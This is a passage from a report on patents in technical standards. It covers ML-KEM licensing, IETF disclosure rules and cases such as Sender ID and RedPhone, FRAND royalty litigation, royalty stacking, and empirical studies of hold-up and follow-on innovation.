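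That caution had some effect. In *Patents and post-quantum crypto*, Hoffman and Celi (2023) told an IETF meeting that some people were privately "very worried about the patents" and might be unable to implement Kyber. Others had said publicly that they were not concerned. In *WG Last Call*, from February 2026, Josefsson objected to a draft for using ML-KEM on its own in TLS, partly because that use might fall outside the licence. The published excerpts of the licence do not limit which protocols may use the algorithm, so they give the objection little support. The draft went on to the IETF's last round of comments in July 2026.

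### How quickly ML-KEM spread

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, publishes figures on post-quantum key exchange. According to CWI's *NIST standardizes quantum-safe cryptography methods*, 17.1% of clients used Kyber on August 5, 2024, about a week before the final standard. By October 2025 the figure for ML-KEM was about 50%, according to Preuß Mattsson (2025). Antipov's *ML-KEM* puts it at up to two-thirds of human traffic on Cloudflare's network at the start of December 2026. Most of these connections combine ML-KEM with Curve25519, just as Google's experiment combined New Hope with Curve25519.

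Eight years after OpenSSL released code for elliptic curves, only about a tenth of TLS servers supported them. The two measures are not the same, but the contrast is large enough to show that two groups of patents did not keep ML-KEM out of ordinary web browsing once NIST had licensed them.

It is less clear how much of the growth came from the licences. Google, Apple and Cloudflare were using Kyber before the final standard brought the Ding licence into effect. These companies could afford lawyers and could replace the method quickly if something went wrong. Updates to a few browsers and one large network can also change the Cloudflare figure a lot, while a small manufacturer that avoided ML-KEM because of patents would hardly affect it. The licences may have mattered most to such manufacturers, but no published figures count them separately.

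Adoption of the signature standards shows how much factors other than patents matter. Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that MITRE, an American research organisation, found key exchange already shipping while signatures lagged. Companies have a reason to replace key exchange early because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later with a quantum computer, but they cannot use a future quantum computer to forge a signature that someone checks today. The main new signatures are also too large to fit in a single internet packet, so some applications must be redesigned to use them.

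## The IETF's patent disclosure rules, and two cases that tested them

NIST obtained free licences for Kyber by negotiating with the patent owners while it had an alternative ready. The IETF instead requires participants to disclose the patents they know about, and leaves its working groups to decide what to do with the information. It does not negotiate or buy licences, and anyone can join its work without signing a membership agreement.

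*Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017) sets out the current policy, known as RFC 8179 or BCP 79. A working group may adopt patented technology if it thinks the benefits justify doing so. The IETF takes no position on whether a patent is valid or covers a particular standard.

### Who must disclose, and what

The duty to disclose falls on individuals, because the IETF treats participants as representing themselves, not their companies. It applies to anyone who submits a draft or acts to influence a discussion about one. In a blog post about the new rules, the IETF (2017) warned that even a silent thumbs-down during a presentation could count as acting to influence the discussion.

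Participants must disclose a patent or application if they believe it covers, or may eventually cover, a written proposal they are working on, whether or not they wrote it. The duty also applies to patents that belong to their employer or sponsor, and to patents they profit from. Their employer can file the disclosure for them.

The duty to disclose covers only patents that are "reasonably and personally known" to the participant, meaning those the person knows about and those someone in the same job would be expected to know about. If a company with 20,000 patents sends a router engineer to a working group, the engineer must disclose a relevant application that a colleague on the same project filed, but need not search the company's patents. The company cannot avoid the duty by deliberately keeping the engineer ignorant of the application. An engineer whose employer forbids disclosure must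 stay out of the work on that technology.

Participants must file a notice as soon as reasonably possible after the proposal appears, or after they learn of the patent, but the policy sets no number of days. The notice gives the patent numbers, or states that the application is unpublished, and names the inventors, the IETF document and the draft version. The holder must update the notice when the application is published, granted or abandoned, or when the document changes enough for further patents to cover it. A general announcement that a company may have patents on IETF work does not satisfy the rule unless the company also commits to license all of them free of charge.

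### What a notice promises, and what it does not

A patent holder can use the notice to declare licence terms. The holder can state that nobody needs a licence, offer a royalty-free one, or offer one on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which may include a fee. The IETF encourages these declarations because they help engineers compare designs, but it does not require them.

Since 2017, patent holders have not been allowed to revoke a licensing declaration. Companies rely on these promises when they build products, so a holder that has offered a free licence cannot start charging once the products have shipped. If it sells the patent, it must make the promise binding on the buyer. The policy can bind a buyer only as far as the law allows, and an implementer might still have to go to court to hold a new owner to the promise.

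A notice does not block publication, even if the holder refuses to say anything about licences. The IETF may ask for an assurance, and its steering group, the IESG, may wait for an answer. If a notice could block publication, anyone could halt a standard by filing one, since the IETF does not check whether the patent is relevant. This is a realistic concern. Brim describes a claimant who told a group working on internationalised domain names that the whole IETF was infringing its rights. Members consulted their own lawyers, concluded that the claims did not overlap with their work, and carried on.

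The IETF also declines to judge whether licence terms are reasonable. If two unrelated organisations have implemented a specification, the IESG presumes that the terms are reasonable, though anyone may challenge this. The presumption holds even if the implementers decided that they did not need a licence, so the implementations show only that the patent did not deter them.

The IETF's disclosure rules do not bind people who do not take part in its work, because they have not agreed to them. The IETF can only invite them to file a notice voluntarily. Brim warned that a patent holder might follow a group's work without taking part and come forward late. A standard may therefore be covered by patents even if no one has filed a notice.

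### The PPP exception

The IETF required more of patent holders in the early 1990s. A holder had to give the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation, a free licence and promise everyone else fair terms. The holder also had to post a licence form online that anyone could accept by completing and returning it.

This rule caused trouble for PPP, the protocol that home computers used to connect over telephone lines. A working group had written two additions to PPP, one to control compression and one to control encryption. Motorola announced that two of its patents might cover them. It was willing to license the patents and had already sent an agreement to several companies, but it would not post a form. In June 1995 a Motorola vice president wrote that attaching a licence agreement to a standard would be "most unusual", and offered a general promise of reasonable terms instead.

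The group found that it could design around the patents, but some members thought the result was much worse and said they would implement the original compression protocol whatever the IETF approved. The IESG then granted an exception that accepted Motorola's general promise, as Kastenholz (1996) records in *Variance for The PPP Compression Control Protocol*. Kastenholz acknowledged the risk that Motorola could approve some applicants quickly and keep others waiting.

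Eight months later, the IETF adopted the policy that today's rules are based on. The timing suggests that the PPP case influenced the change. Brim concluded that even well-meaning patent holders resist stating specific terms in public, and that if forced to, they will probably state their worst terms, so engineers would learn little.

### The stricter rule for security

Bradner and Contreras write in section 7 of the policy that working groups generally prefer technology with no known patent claims, or with an offer of free licensing. For most technology this is only a preference, and a group may choose a mechanism that carries royalties if it considers the mechanism good enough to justify the cost.

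The rule for mandatory security features is stricter. An IETF specification may make a security technology mandatory to implement only if nobody is known to claim a patent on it, or if all implementers can get a royalty-free licence. An exception requires a very good reason, which the group must document and the IETF as a whole must accept by consensus. Optional security features in the same specification are exempt.

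Many IETF specifications require every product to support a particular security method, so that any two products have at least one in common. If that method carried a royalty, every manufacturer that followed the specification would have to pay it.

The rule appeared in the 2004 version of the policy, which described it as a consensus that had developed within the IETF. The policy does not name the cases behind it, but they probably include the IETF's earlier decisions about RSA and SRP. In 1993 the IETF required RSA for encrypted email. By the end of the decade its main security protocols required free methods instead, and in 2002 the storage group stopped requiring SRP. Working groups seem to have been following the rule before it was written down. The 2017 revision tightened it by requiring consensus for any exception.

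### Sender ID and forged email

The basic email protocol lets a sender claim any address. In 2004 an IETF working group called MARID was trying to fix this with the domain name system (DNS), the Internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. The owner of a domain such as bank.example would publish a list in the DNS of the servers allowed to send its mail. A server receiving a message claiming to be from bank.example could then reject it if the sending server was not on the list.

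The group disagreed about which address to check. A message has an envelope address, which the sending server provides during delivery and which receives any failure notices. It also has addresses in its header, including the "From" line that readers see. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF), which volunteers had developed outside the IETF, checked the envelope address, so a server could reject a forgery before accepting the rest of the message. Sender ID, which Microsoft backed, searched the header for the address of the party most likely to be responsible for the message.

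Supporters of Sender ID wanted it to check an address the reader would see, but it did not always do so. If a message had a separate "Sender" line, Sender ID checked that line instead of the "From" line. A forger could put their own domain on the "Sender" line and a bank's on the "From" line, and many mail programs would show only the bank's.

On August 24, 2004, Microsoft (2004) notified the IETF that an unpublished patent application covered the two Sender ID specifications in combination, and offered a royalty-free licence. Three weeks later it listed applications in the United States, Europe, Japan, China, South Korea and India. The patent office published the US application on September 16, so engineers outside Microsoft could not read the claims for most of the dispute.

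The licence cost nothing, but free software projects could not meet its conditions. Each developer had to sign an agreement with Microsoft and could not pass the rights on. If a volunteer signed the agreement and published a mail filter, everyone who later modified and republished it would need to sign too. The licence also covered only software that complied with the specification, so developers would have had no licence for modified versions that departed from it.

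On September 2, the Apache Software Foundation, which publishes the spam filter SpamAssassin, refused to implement Sender ID. Its officers wrote in *DEPLOY* (2004), an open letter to the group, that they had raised the problem in March and that a lawyer had been negotiating with Microsoft since July. They would have accepted a transfer of the patents to a non-profit body such as the Internet Society. Two days later the Debian project, which develops a free operating system, also refused. It wrote in its own *DEPLOY* (2004) that it would have had to remove Sender ID even from programs whose developers had included it.

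Companies with many lawyers also backed away. A chronology by Cover Pages (2004), a reference site on technical standards, reports that the internet provider EarthLink declined to deploy Sender ID because Microsoft had not disclosed its full terms. AOL chose SPF for checking incoming mail but continued to publish records that Sender ID could use.

The group could not easily design around the patent application either, because its claims were still secret and nobody could say with confidence which alternatives would avoid them. On September 11 the chairs found rough consensus that the group should not ignore the claims and that members could not tell what they covered. The chairs concluded that the group should not work on alternatives that the application might reasonably cover.

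### Why the group closed

The IETF closed MARID on September 22. According to the IESG's *WG Action* (2004), members had disagreed from the start about what domain owners should publish and how receivers should check it, and having to evaluate licences had made agreement harder.

Ted Hardie, who oversaw the group for the IETF, went further two weeks later in a message titled *Re: Shuffle those deck chairs!* Hardie argued that the patent dispute was a symptom of the disagreement, because people who already opposed checking the header used the patent as another argument. Hardie believed that if the group had strongly agreed on Sender ID, it would have looked for ways to avoid or live with the patent. The message also pointed out that the licence terms seemed to be copied from ones the IETF had accepted elsewhere.

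Hardie knew the group well but was also defending the decision to close it. The technical dispute was real and had begun before Microsoft's notice, so a better licence might not have saved the group. But the dispute does not explain why Apache and Debian refused to ship Sender ID. Both cited the licence, and Debian said it could support other Internet standards.

### SPF and DKIM afterwards

In 2006 the IETF published both SPF and Sender ID as experiments, to see which one people would use. Kucherawy (2012), in *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments*, collected the results:

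| Measure | SPF | Sender ID |
|---|---|---|
| Domains of the million most visited websites with a record | 39.6% | 0.5% |
| 278,353 domains seen in email traffic with a record | 53.9% | 2.6% |
| Listed software | 6 libraries, 22 mail servers, many add-ons | 13 commercial products, no free ones |

The first two rows understate the use of Sender ID, because its software could also read SPF records. Still, few domain owners had published a record specifically for Sender ID. The lack of free software is unsurprising given the licence, since many of the most common mail servers were free programs.

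SPF also had a head start. Many domains were already using it when its developers brought it to the IETF, and an owner who had published an SPF record had little reason to publish a second record. In October 2006 Microsoft promised not to assert its patents against people who implemented Sender ID, so they no longer had to sign a licence. Sender ID still did not catch on, but this does not show that the earlier terms were harmless, because SPF may have been too far ahead by then.

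The public seems to have lost little. In a sample of about 150,000 messages, the two methods gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time. Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, found that they agreed on about 80% of billions of messages. Kucherawy found no evidence that either was substantially more accurate in practice.

SPF became a proposed standard in 2014. It works alongside DKIM, which the IETF standardised in 2007. With DKIM, the sending domain signs each message and publishes the public key in the DNS. The signature usually survives forwarding, but SPF often fails because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list.

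DKIM grew partly out of Yahoo's DomainKeys, on which Yahoo held a patent. But Yahoo offered its DomainKeys software under the GPL, a widely used free software licence, and under a separate patent licence, and free mail software adopted DKIM. The contrast with Sender ID suggests that developers objected more to Microsoft's conditions than to the existence of a patent.

Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required large senders to use both SPF and DKIM, along with DMARC, a later system that ties the results of the two checks to the visible "From" address. Email users got the protection Sender ID's supporters had wanted for that address, but it took about a decade longer.

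### RedPhone and the TLS authorization extension

The second case began when a participant disclosed a patent application too late. TLS can confirm the identity of each side of a connection, but not what each side is allowed to do. In 2006 the IETF was considering an extension that would let the two sides exchange this information when they connect. For example, a hospital's server could receive a signed statement that a visitor was a doctor with access to certain records.

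Mark Brown, one of the extension's two authors, worked for RedPhone Security, which had applied for a patent in September 2005. The IESG approved the extension as a proposed standard on June 27, 2006. RedPhone filed its patent notice five months later, on November 29.

Brown told the IESG that he had known of the patent application when he submitted the draft. The IESG withdrew its approval on February 26, 2007. Its *Withdrawal of Approval and Second Last Call* (2007) explains that a disclosure filed after approval is not prompt and that the duty to disclose covers unpublished applications. The IESG asked whether people still wanted the standard now that they knew about the claim, rather than rejecting the extension because of the patent.

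Brown apologised. In a message quoted in *Re: Withdrawal of Approval and Second Last Call*, he wrote that he had thought the standard patent statement at the top of the draft was enough. Every draft at the time carried that statement, in which the authors promised to disclose any patents they knew of, so readers could learn nothing about RedPhone from it. Brown had also believed that unpublished applications were exempt, but a follow-up message, *RE: Withdrawal of Approval*, shows that he accepted the correction.

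The IETF did not reach consensus to publish the extension as a standard, and a later proposal to publish it as an experiment also failed. According to the IESG's *Fourth Last Call* (2009), a substantial part of the community objected to publication in any form because of the licence terms.

RedPhone Security (2008) then narrowed its claim. It said nobody needed a licence to send and receive authorisation data as the draft described, but that its patent claims might cover four ways of producing or using the data. These included storing legal agreements and using the data to find the right one, and checking the sender against a stored list of people who had signed agreements. RedPhone promised fair and non-discriminatory licences for these uses, but did not say they would be free.

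A programmer could therefore write the extension without a licence, while a hospital that used it to look up contracts might need one. The free TLS library GnuTLS had already removed its support after an earlier notice. The Free Software Foundation wrote in *FSF's comment on draft-housley-tls-authz-extns* (2009) that the new terms did not give GnuTLS enough assurance to restore support. The foundation also ran an email campaign against the standard.

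One participant replied in *Re: FSF's comment on draft-housley-tls-authz-extns* that most patent notices at the IETF probably gave free software no better assurance. In *The FSF, IETF and Use Patents*, Nottingham (2009) pointed out that the campaign concerned patents on using the protocol rather than on implementing it, though he considered use patents a real evil.

Almost any protocol can serve a patented purpose, but a patent on a way of selling books online does not encumber every protocol that carries the order. By that reasoning, the foundation's objection went too far, because the extension had uses outside RedPhone's claims, such as carrying an ordinary statement of a user's role. But a library's developers cannot know how their users will use the code, so they had reason to be cautious.

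The IESG approved the extension as an experiment in October 2009, and the IETF published it in May 2010, according to *TLS-authz*, a page on the wiki of the campaign group End Software Patents. The patent was clearly the main cause of the delay and the lower status. The IESG had approved the same extension as a standard before it knew of the patent application, and the IESG's *Document Action* (2009) notes that nobody raised a technical problem in four rounds of comments, though the chairs of the TLS group objected that such a large addition should have gone through their group.

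### Sanctions for late disclosure

The IETF had penalised the draft but had no agreed list of penalties for the person who broke the rule. RFC 6701, *Sanctions Available for Application to Violators of IETF IPR Policy* (Farrel and Resnick, 2012), provided one. The mildest are a private conversation and a private warning. The IETF can also criticise someone publicly, remove them as editor of a document, or move their name from the list of authors to the acknowledgements. It can abandon the document and, in serious cases, suspend the person's right to post to its mailing lists.

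Bortzmeyer (2012), in *RFC 6701 : Sanctions Available for Application to Violators of IETF IPR Policy*, attributes the list to two spectacular recent cases, which he does not name when introducing it. RedPhone may not be one of them, because that dispute was already several years old.

These sanctions matter to engineers whose reputations depend on the IETF, but much less to a company that expects large royalties, because none of them cancels a patent or grants a licence. Bradner and Contreras note that a court might refuse to enforce a patent whose holder broke the disclosure rules, but an implementer would have to be sued or bring a case to find out.

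### Disclosure or a duty to license for free

From late 2006 to late 2008, the IETF received about 130 patent notices a year, including updates to earlier ones. This estimate comes from the numbers on two RedPhone notices, 767 in November 2006 and 1026 two years later. Volunteers in the working groups have to work out which notices matter, and Hardie complained that MARID had got lost in legal details that almost none of its members were qualified to judge.

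IETF working groups have responded differently when a patent holder might charge a royalty. The PPP group accepted Motorola's promise, while the storage group made SRP optional. In 2000 the group working on domain names found a patent that some members thought might end its work. The group pressed the holder for licensing terms, preferably free ones, and discussed earlier publications and ways to design around the patent, while members consulted their lawyers. It gradually came to believe that its documents did not infringe. By 2004 it was ignoring the patent, though it still watched for related ones.

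Some standards bodies, including the World Wide Web Consortium, instead require royalty-free terms. Engineers there can spend less time guessing what a patent will cost. But the requirement binds only those who accept it, and a company that expects to earn royalties can choose not to take part. Brim thought the IETF could not adopt such a policy because it has no membership agreement to put it in. The IETF also uses technology from many outside sources, whose owners would not be bound.

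A rule requiring free licences would have helped most with PPP and SRP, if Motorola and Lucent had stayed at the IETF and accepted it. It would have done little for the TLS extension, because RedPhone said the protocol itself did not infringe. Sender ID's licence was already free, so the rule would have solved that problem only if it had also banned signed agreements and limits on passing the rights on.

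The IETF's rule on mandatory security features is a reasonable compromise. It lets patent holders charge for their inventions but keeps royalties out of the one mechanism that every product must include. Its weakness is that it covers only royalties, not other licence conditions. Microsoft's 2004 licence would have satisfied it, so a working group could have followed the rule and still required a mechanism that Apache and Debian would not ship. The same rules apply to the patent notices filed in 2026 on drafts about AI agents, so a group that wants free software to implement its work has to check the conditions of any royalty-free offer.

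## FRAND licensing and its disputes

Unlike the IETF, most bodies that write telecommunications standards ask holders of essential patents to promise fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) licences. The promise does not specify how large the fee may be, so companies have been taking that question to court for more than a decade. Most of the disputes concern phones, Wi-Fi and video, but the same terms apply to any patented security mechanism that such a standard requires.

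### What a FRAND promise leaves open

A patent holder usually makes its FRAND promise in a letter or form filed with the standards body. By 2020 companies had declared about 95,000 patents essential to 5G, according to the UK government. Many of these are probably not essential, because companies declare their own patents essential and the standards bodies generally do not check these claims.

Lemley surveyed the patent rules of dozens of standards bodies in 2000 and found that they varied widely, largely by accident, and that it was unclear how anyone could enforce them. American courts have since settled part of the enforcement question. According to McDermott's *Ninth Circuit Rules on RAND/SEP Licensing*, the trial court in *Microsoft v. Motorola* held that a patent holder's promise to license on FRAND terms is a contract, which companies using the standard can enforce even though they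 did not sign it. In the Innovatio case, another court held that such a promise also binds later buyers of the patents.

The FRAND promise does not specify what the royalty is a percentage of. One percent of a $1,000 phone is $10, while one percent of a $3 chip inside it is 3 cents. It is also unclear who is entitled to a licence. Patent owners often prefer to license the makers of finished products, because those products sell for more than chips, but chip makers want licences so that they can sell chips free of patent claims. In 2018 a US judge ruled that Qualcomm had to license rival chip makers. An appeals court reversed the wider judgment in 2020 without deciding whether Qualcomm had to license them.

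Courts also differ on whether an owner who has made the promise can have a product banned. Since the US Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, American judges have had to ask whether money would be an adequate remedy, and an owner who has promised to license for a fee has trouble arguing that it would not. In *Huawei v. ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice allowed bans, but only if the owner first warns the implementer and makes a specific FRAND offer if the implementer wants a licence. The UK Supreme Court went further in 2020, holding that English courts may set the terms of a worldwide licence and ban the British sales of a company that refuses them.

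### Microsoft v. Motorola

In October 2010 Motorola sent Microsoft two letters, one about its Wi-Fi patents and the other about its patents on H.264, a video compression method. Motorola had promised the standards bodies reasonable and non-discriminatory terms for both. In the first letter, quoted in the court text published by WIPO, Motorola asked for 2.25% of the price of each Wi-Fi product and a licence to Microsoft's own Wi-Fi patents in return. It wanted the percentage to apply to the whole Xbox 360 rather than to a component. In the second letter it asked for the same percentage for its video patents.

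Microsoft sued Motorola for breach of contract. To decide whether Motorola had broken its promise, a jury needed to know what a reasonable royalty was, so Judge James Robart held a separate trial in November 2012 to set one.

Robart imagined a negotiation between the two companies. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Provides Guidance on RAND Licensing Obligations* explains that it had to take place before the standard was adopted, so that Motorola could not charge extra because manufacturers no longer had a choice. Robart adapted a list of factors that American courts use for ordinary patent royalties. His version covered how much the patents contributed to the standard, how much the standard contributed to the product, and what Microsoft would owe other patent owners.

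For Wi-Fi, Robart averaged three figures to get 3.471 cents per unit. A group of patent owners who licensed their Wi-Fi patents together had rates that implied 6.114 cents for Motorola. A 1% royalty on a Wi-Fi chip came to about 3.5 cents, and a consultants' valuation for Motorola implied 0.8 cents. For video, Robart estimated that Motorola would have earned 0.185 cents per unit from a similar group, and tripled this because members also get access to each other's patents.

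| Patents | Motorola's demand on a $200 console | Court's range | Court's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi | $4.50 | 0.8 to 19.5 cents | 3.471 cents for an Xbox, 0.8 cents for other products |
| Video | $4.50 | 0.555 to 16.389 cents | 0.555 cents |

The demand for the Wi-Fi patents was about 130 times the court's rate. Robart chose the bottom of the video range because, according to Mondaq's *What Is a RAND Licensing Rate*, he found no reason for Microsoft to pay more. Microsoft's total bill was about $1.8 million a year.

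Motorola had meanwhile won a ban on some Microsoft products in Germany. Robart ordered Motorola not to enforce the ban, and the appeals court upheld his order. In 2013 a jury found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.5 million, mostly for the cost of moving its European warehouse out of Germany. The appeals court upheld the result in 2015.

### Innovatio and the price of a Wi-Fi chip

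Innovatio bought Wi-Fi patents and sued businesses that used Wi-Fi, including coffee shops (Comparative Patent Remedies, *Judge Holderman's RAND ruling in In re Innovatio IP Ventures*, 2013). Cisco and other manufacturers then went to court to defend their equipment. Innovatio wanted about $4 to $40 per product (Essential Patent Blog, *Public Version of Judge Holderman’s RAND Determination in Innovatio WiFi SEP Litigation*, 2013). Finnegan reports that it asked for $16.17 per tablet.

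Judge James Holderman based Innovatio's royalty on the profit from a Wi-Fi chip. An average chip sold for $14.85 and earned its maker 12.1%, or about $1.80, which Holderman treated as the most that all Wi-Fi patents could be worth per chip. He assumed that about 3,000 patents were essential to Wi-Fi and that the best 300 accounted for 84% of their value. Innovatio's 19 patents were among the 300, so its share was $1.80 × 84% × 19/300, or about 9.6 cents. The court's exact figure was 9.56 cents per chip, according to Justia's *Innovatio IP Ventures, LLC, Patent Litigation*.

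This method keeps total royalties within the profit on the chip, but it depends heavily on estimates. If 6,000 patents had been essential and the top 600 had held the same share of the value as the top 300, Innovatio would have received half as much. The method also treats all 300 top patents as equally valuable.

Mallinson (2013), in *Absurd (F)RAND licensing-rate determinations for SEPs*, called the rates in both cases unreasonably low. Part of the disagreement is about whether to base the royalty on the chip or on the whole device. A chip's price reflects competition among chip makers, and Wi-Fi may add more to a tablet's value than the profit on the chip. But a percentage of the tablet's price would also pay the patent owner for the screen and battery, which the patents did not improve.

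### How small royalties add up

Suppose a $60 home camera relies on six standards, and five different companies hold essential patents on each. If each of the 30 owners charges 0.5% of the price, or 30 cents, the royalties total $9. A manufacturer that would have made $6 per camera before royalties now loses $3, even though each royalty is small. At the court's Wi-Fi rate of 3.471 cents each, the 30 royalties would total $1.04.

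This problem is called royalty stacking. Robart found at least 92 owners of essential Wi-Fi patents. By the time of the trial, Motorola was asking for between 1.15% and 1.73% of the product's price. If all 92 had received even the lower rate, Wi-Fi royalties alone would have exceeded the price of the Xbox.

Stacking can also leave the patent owners worse off, because each owner ignores the sales that the others lose when it raises its royalty. Suppose a device would sell 10 million units without royalties and lose a million sales for every dollar of royalty. A single owner of all the patents would charge $5 per unit, sell 5 million units and collect $25 million. If four owners each hold a patent and set their royalties separately, each does best by charging $2. The combined royalty is then $8, only 2 million units sell, and the four owners collect $16 million in total.

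Owners can avoid this by forming a patent pool, which licenses their patents together for one fee. But a pool can also charge too much, and a manufacturer may have no practical alternative. Tesla objected to the flat rate charged by Avanci, a licensing platform for patents used in connected cars, and in July 2026 the UK Supreme Court allowed Tesla's appeal (World IP Review's *Tesla eyes 5G rollout in UK* (2026)). WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reads the decision as confirming that companies seeking a licence may bring FRAND claims against pools.

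The total royalty actually paid on a smartphone is disputed. Armstrong, Mueller and Syrett, lawyers from Intel and WilmerHale, added up published royalty demands in *The Smartphone Royalty Stack* (2014) and got about $120 for a $400 phone. Galetovic, Haber and Zaretzki (2018) added up what patent owners reported earning and got between 3% and 4% of the value of phones sold. The gap is large partly because few companies pay the advertised rate. Large manufacturers trade patents with each other or negotiate discounts, and some pay nothing. A new company with no patents to trade may pay more than the average.

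### Per-copy fees and free software

A royalty of a few cents is small for a company that sells consoles, but developers who give away an encryption library have no sales revenue to pay it from. If 100 million people installed a library subject to Robart's Wi-Fi rate, its developers would owe $3.47 million. They also could not count the copies, because free software licences let anyone copy and redistribute the program.

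Some free software licences, such as version 2 of the GPL, forbid a developer to distribute a program if the developer's patent licence does not let every recipient redistribute it without royalties. Others have no such clause, so the developer can publish the code without infringing copyright, but everyone who uses it still has to deal with the patent owner.

Patent owners can point out that Android phones contain a lot of free software and also use cellular patents that carry royalties. This arrangement works because a company sells the phones and can pay a fee on each one. Security libraries also run on servers and personal computers where nobody has sold the software, so there is no obvious party to charge royalties.

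A large company can sometimes pay the patent fees for other users of a standard. In 2013 Cisco published free source code for H.264 video and offered a compiled copy on which it would pay the fees. It could afford this because the patent pool capped each company's annual payments. The offer covered only copies that Cisco itself distributed, so anyone who compiled the same code had to arrange a licence. This would be a serious limitation for security software, because Linux distributions normally compile programs themselves, and administrators may need to install a modified version to fix a dangerous flaw before the company paying the fees has released one.

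A security mechanism with a per-copy fee is likely to appear in phones and routers but not in the free libraries that much of the Internet depends on. Red Hat left elliptic-curve cryptography out of its systems for years over patent fears, even though it faced no such fee. The shared patent policy of ITU, ISO and IEC, unlike the IETF's, has no stricter rule for security features.

### Hold-up and hold-out

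Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro (2007) gave the best-known account of hold-up in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*. Hold-up means charging users more for a patent once they are locked in than the patent holder could have charged before. In their theory, the patent holder can charge more because it can threaten an injunction.

Suppose a patented feature is worth $1 more per unit than the best free alternative, and the patent has a 50% chance of surviving in court. If the manufacturer negotiates before designing the product, the two sides can split the $1 evenly, and the doubt about the patent halves the owner's share from 50 cents to 25. If the manufacturer has already built the product, switching might cost another $3 per unit. A manufacturer that lost in court and faced a ban would then save $4 per unit by taking a licence, and the owner could expect half of that, or $2. With a 50% chance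 of losing, the manufacturer would pay $1 per unit to settle, four times as much for the same invention. Sales lost during the redesign would raise the price further, and if the feature is part of a standard, a redesign may be impossible.

Patent owners complain of the opposite problem, hold-out, in which a company delays or refuses payment. If a court will only order the company to pay what it should have paid anyway, it has little reason to pay early. For example, a manufacturer that owes $10 million and thinks there is a 60% chance the owner will sue and win would expect to pay $6 million on average if it refused. Legal costs and interest reduce the advantage, but a small patent owner may be unable to afford the lawsuit. A ban makes refusal riskier, which is why the two sides disagree so strongly about bans.

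In *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup*, Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015) used American prices to look for signs of hold-up. They reasoned that if hold-up were widespread, products that depend on many essential patents, such as phones, would improve more slowly or stay more expensive than others. But the quality-adjusted prices of these products had fallen faster than those of other patent-heavy products since the late 1990s. If hold-up had been slowing this fall, prices should have dropped faster after the 2006 *eBay* decision made injunctions harder to get, but they found no such effect.

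Critics reply that phone prices fell mainly because chips got cheaper, and that they might have fallen faster without hold-up. A comparison between industries could also easily miss a small effect from hold-up. If a product's price falls by 10% a year for ten years, and hold-up then adds 5% to the final price, the average fall is still 9.6% a year. The study is good evidence against the claim that hold-up crippled the phone industry, but much weaker evidence that individual patent owners do not overcharge. Contreras (2019) argued in *Much Ado About Hold-Up* that courts can deal with opportunistic behaviour whether or not it is common.

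The price evidence has very little bearing on security. Much security software is free, so its price cannot rise. If a patent owner asks for too much, developers leave the feature out, and a price index does not record what users lost.

In spring 2026, courts in England, China and Germany ruled within two days of each other on what Samsung should pay for a licence to ZTE's cellular patents. The English judge, Richard Meade, set $392 million, according to WilmerHale. He started from a 2020 licence between ZTE and Apple, and raised the rate because ZTE had been under financial pressure from US sanctions and was inexperienced in such negotiations. He rejected Samsung's licences with Ericsson, Nokia and InterDigital as guides, partly because the threat of bans had probably pushed up their prices, which is an example of hold-up.

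The Munich court did not have the Apple licence. It assumed that all cellular patents together should cost 8% of a $170 phone, or $13.60, and multiplied this by ZTE's 5.7% share to get about 77 cents per phone. It took off 30% because Samsung sells so many phones, then added 10% for Samsung's conduct in the negotiations, which was in effect a penalty for hold-out. After further adjustments, it said it would have set $640 million, 63% more than the English court. WilmerHale notes that the court cited no evidence for the 8%, which is at least twice the share that Galetovic and colleagues estimated phone makers pay.

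Existing licences at least show what somebody agreed to pay, though the threat of a sales ban can distort the price. A new field has few such licences, which will be a problem if, as some lawyers predict, FRAND disputes arise over AI agent protocols.

### Studies of patents and later work

*Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) examines whether patents discourage people from building on an invention. The study relies on the fact that the US appeals court for patent cases assigns judges to three-member panels at random. Some judges are more willing than others to invalidate patents, so whether a patent survives depends partly on chance, as in an experiment. Comparing valid and invalid patents without this randomness would be misleading, because courts may be more likely to invalidate patents on unimportant inventions.

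They studied more than 1,300 decisions and counted how often later patents cited each disputed one. Invalidation raised citations by about 50% on average. The effect was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments, and came mostly from small companies building on inventions that large companies had patented. They found no such effect in drugs or chemicals. Sampat and Williams (2019) likewise found that patents on human genes had little effect on later research, in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-on Innovation?*

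Galasso and Schankerman's result is relevant because security mechanisms belong to the fields where they found an effect. But they measured new inventions, whereas adopting a standard means using an existing one. A volunteer who adds OCB to a library does not file a patent, so would not appear in the data. The effect also came mainly from the patents of large companies, while many owners of security patents, including Certicom and Rogaway, were small.

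*Patents and the Performance of Voluntary Standard-Setting Organizations* (Rysman and Simcoe, 2008) examines patents that companies disclosed to standards bodies, including the IETF and IEEE. Later patents cited these patents far more often than they cited similar ones, and continued to cite them for longer. Citations also rose after disclosure. These results suggest that standards bodies both choose important technology and make it more important, although companies may also disclose patents when they expect the technology to become widely used.

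The finding shows that a technology can still spread after a patent on it is disclosed. The patent may still have done harm, because the standard might have spread further without it, and some of the later patents may describe ways around it. The study also cannot show whether a committee made a mechanism optional, as the storage group did with SRP.

*Competing on Standards?* (Simcoe, Graham and Feldman, 2009) found that small companies became more likely to sue over their patents after disclosing them to a standards body, while large companies did not. The same is probably true in security, where specialist firms have owned several of the main patents. Such firms often have few products of their own, so they have little to fear from a countersuit.

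The most useful evidence for free software comes from IBM's 2005 pledge not to assert 500 of its patents against open-source developers. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2016), in *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy*, found that start-ups then released more open-source products in the areas that the patents covered. They measured products rather than citations, and the companies that responded had few patents of their own. Security libraries often depend on volunteers, who, like start-ups, are poorly placed to defend a patent lawsuit, so a pledge should help them too.

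### The law in late 2026

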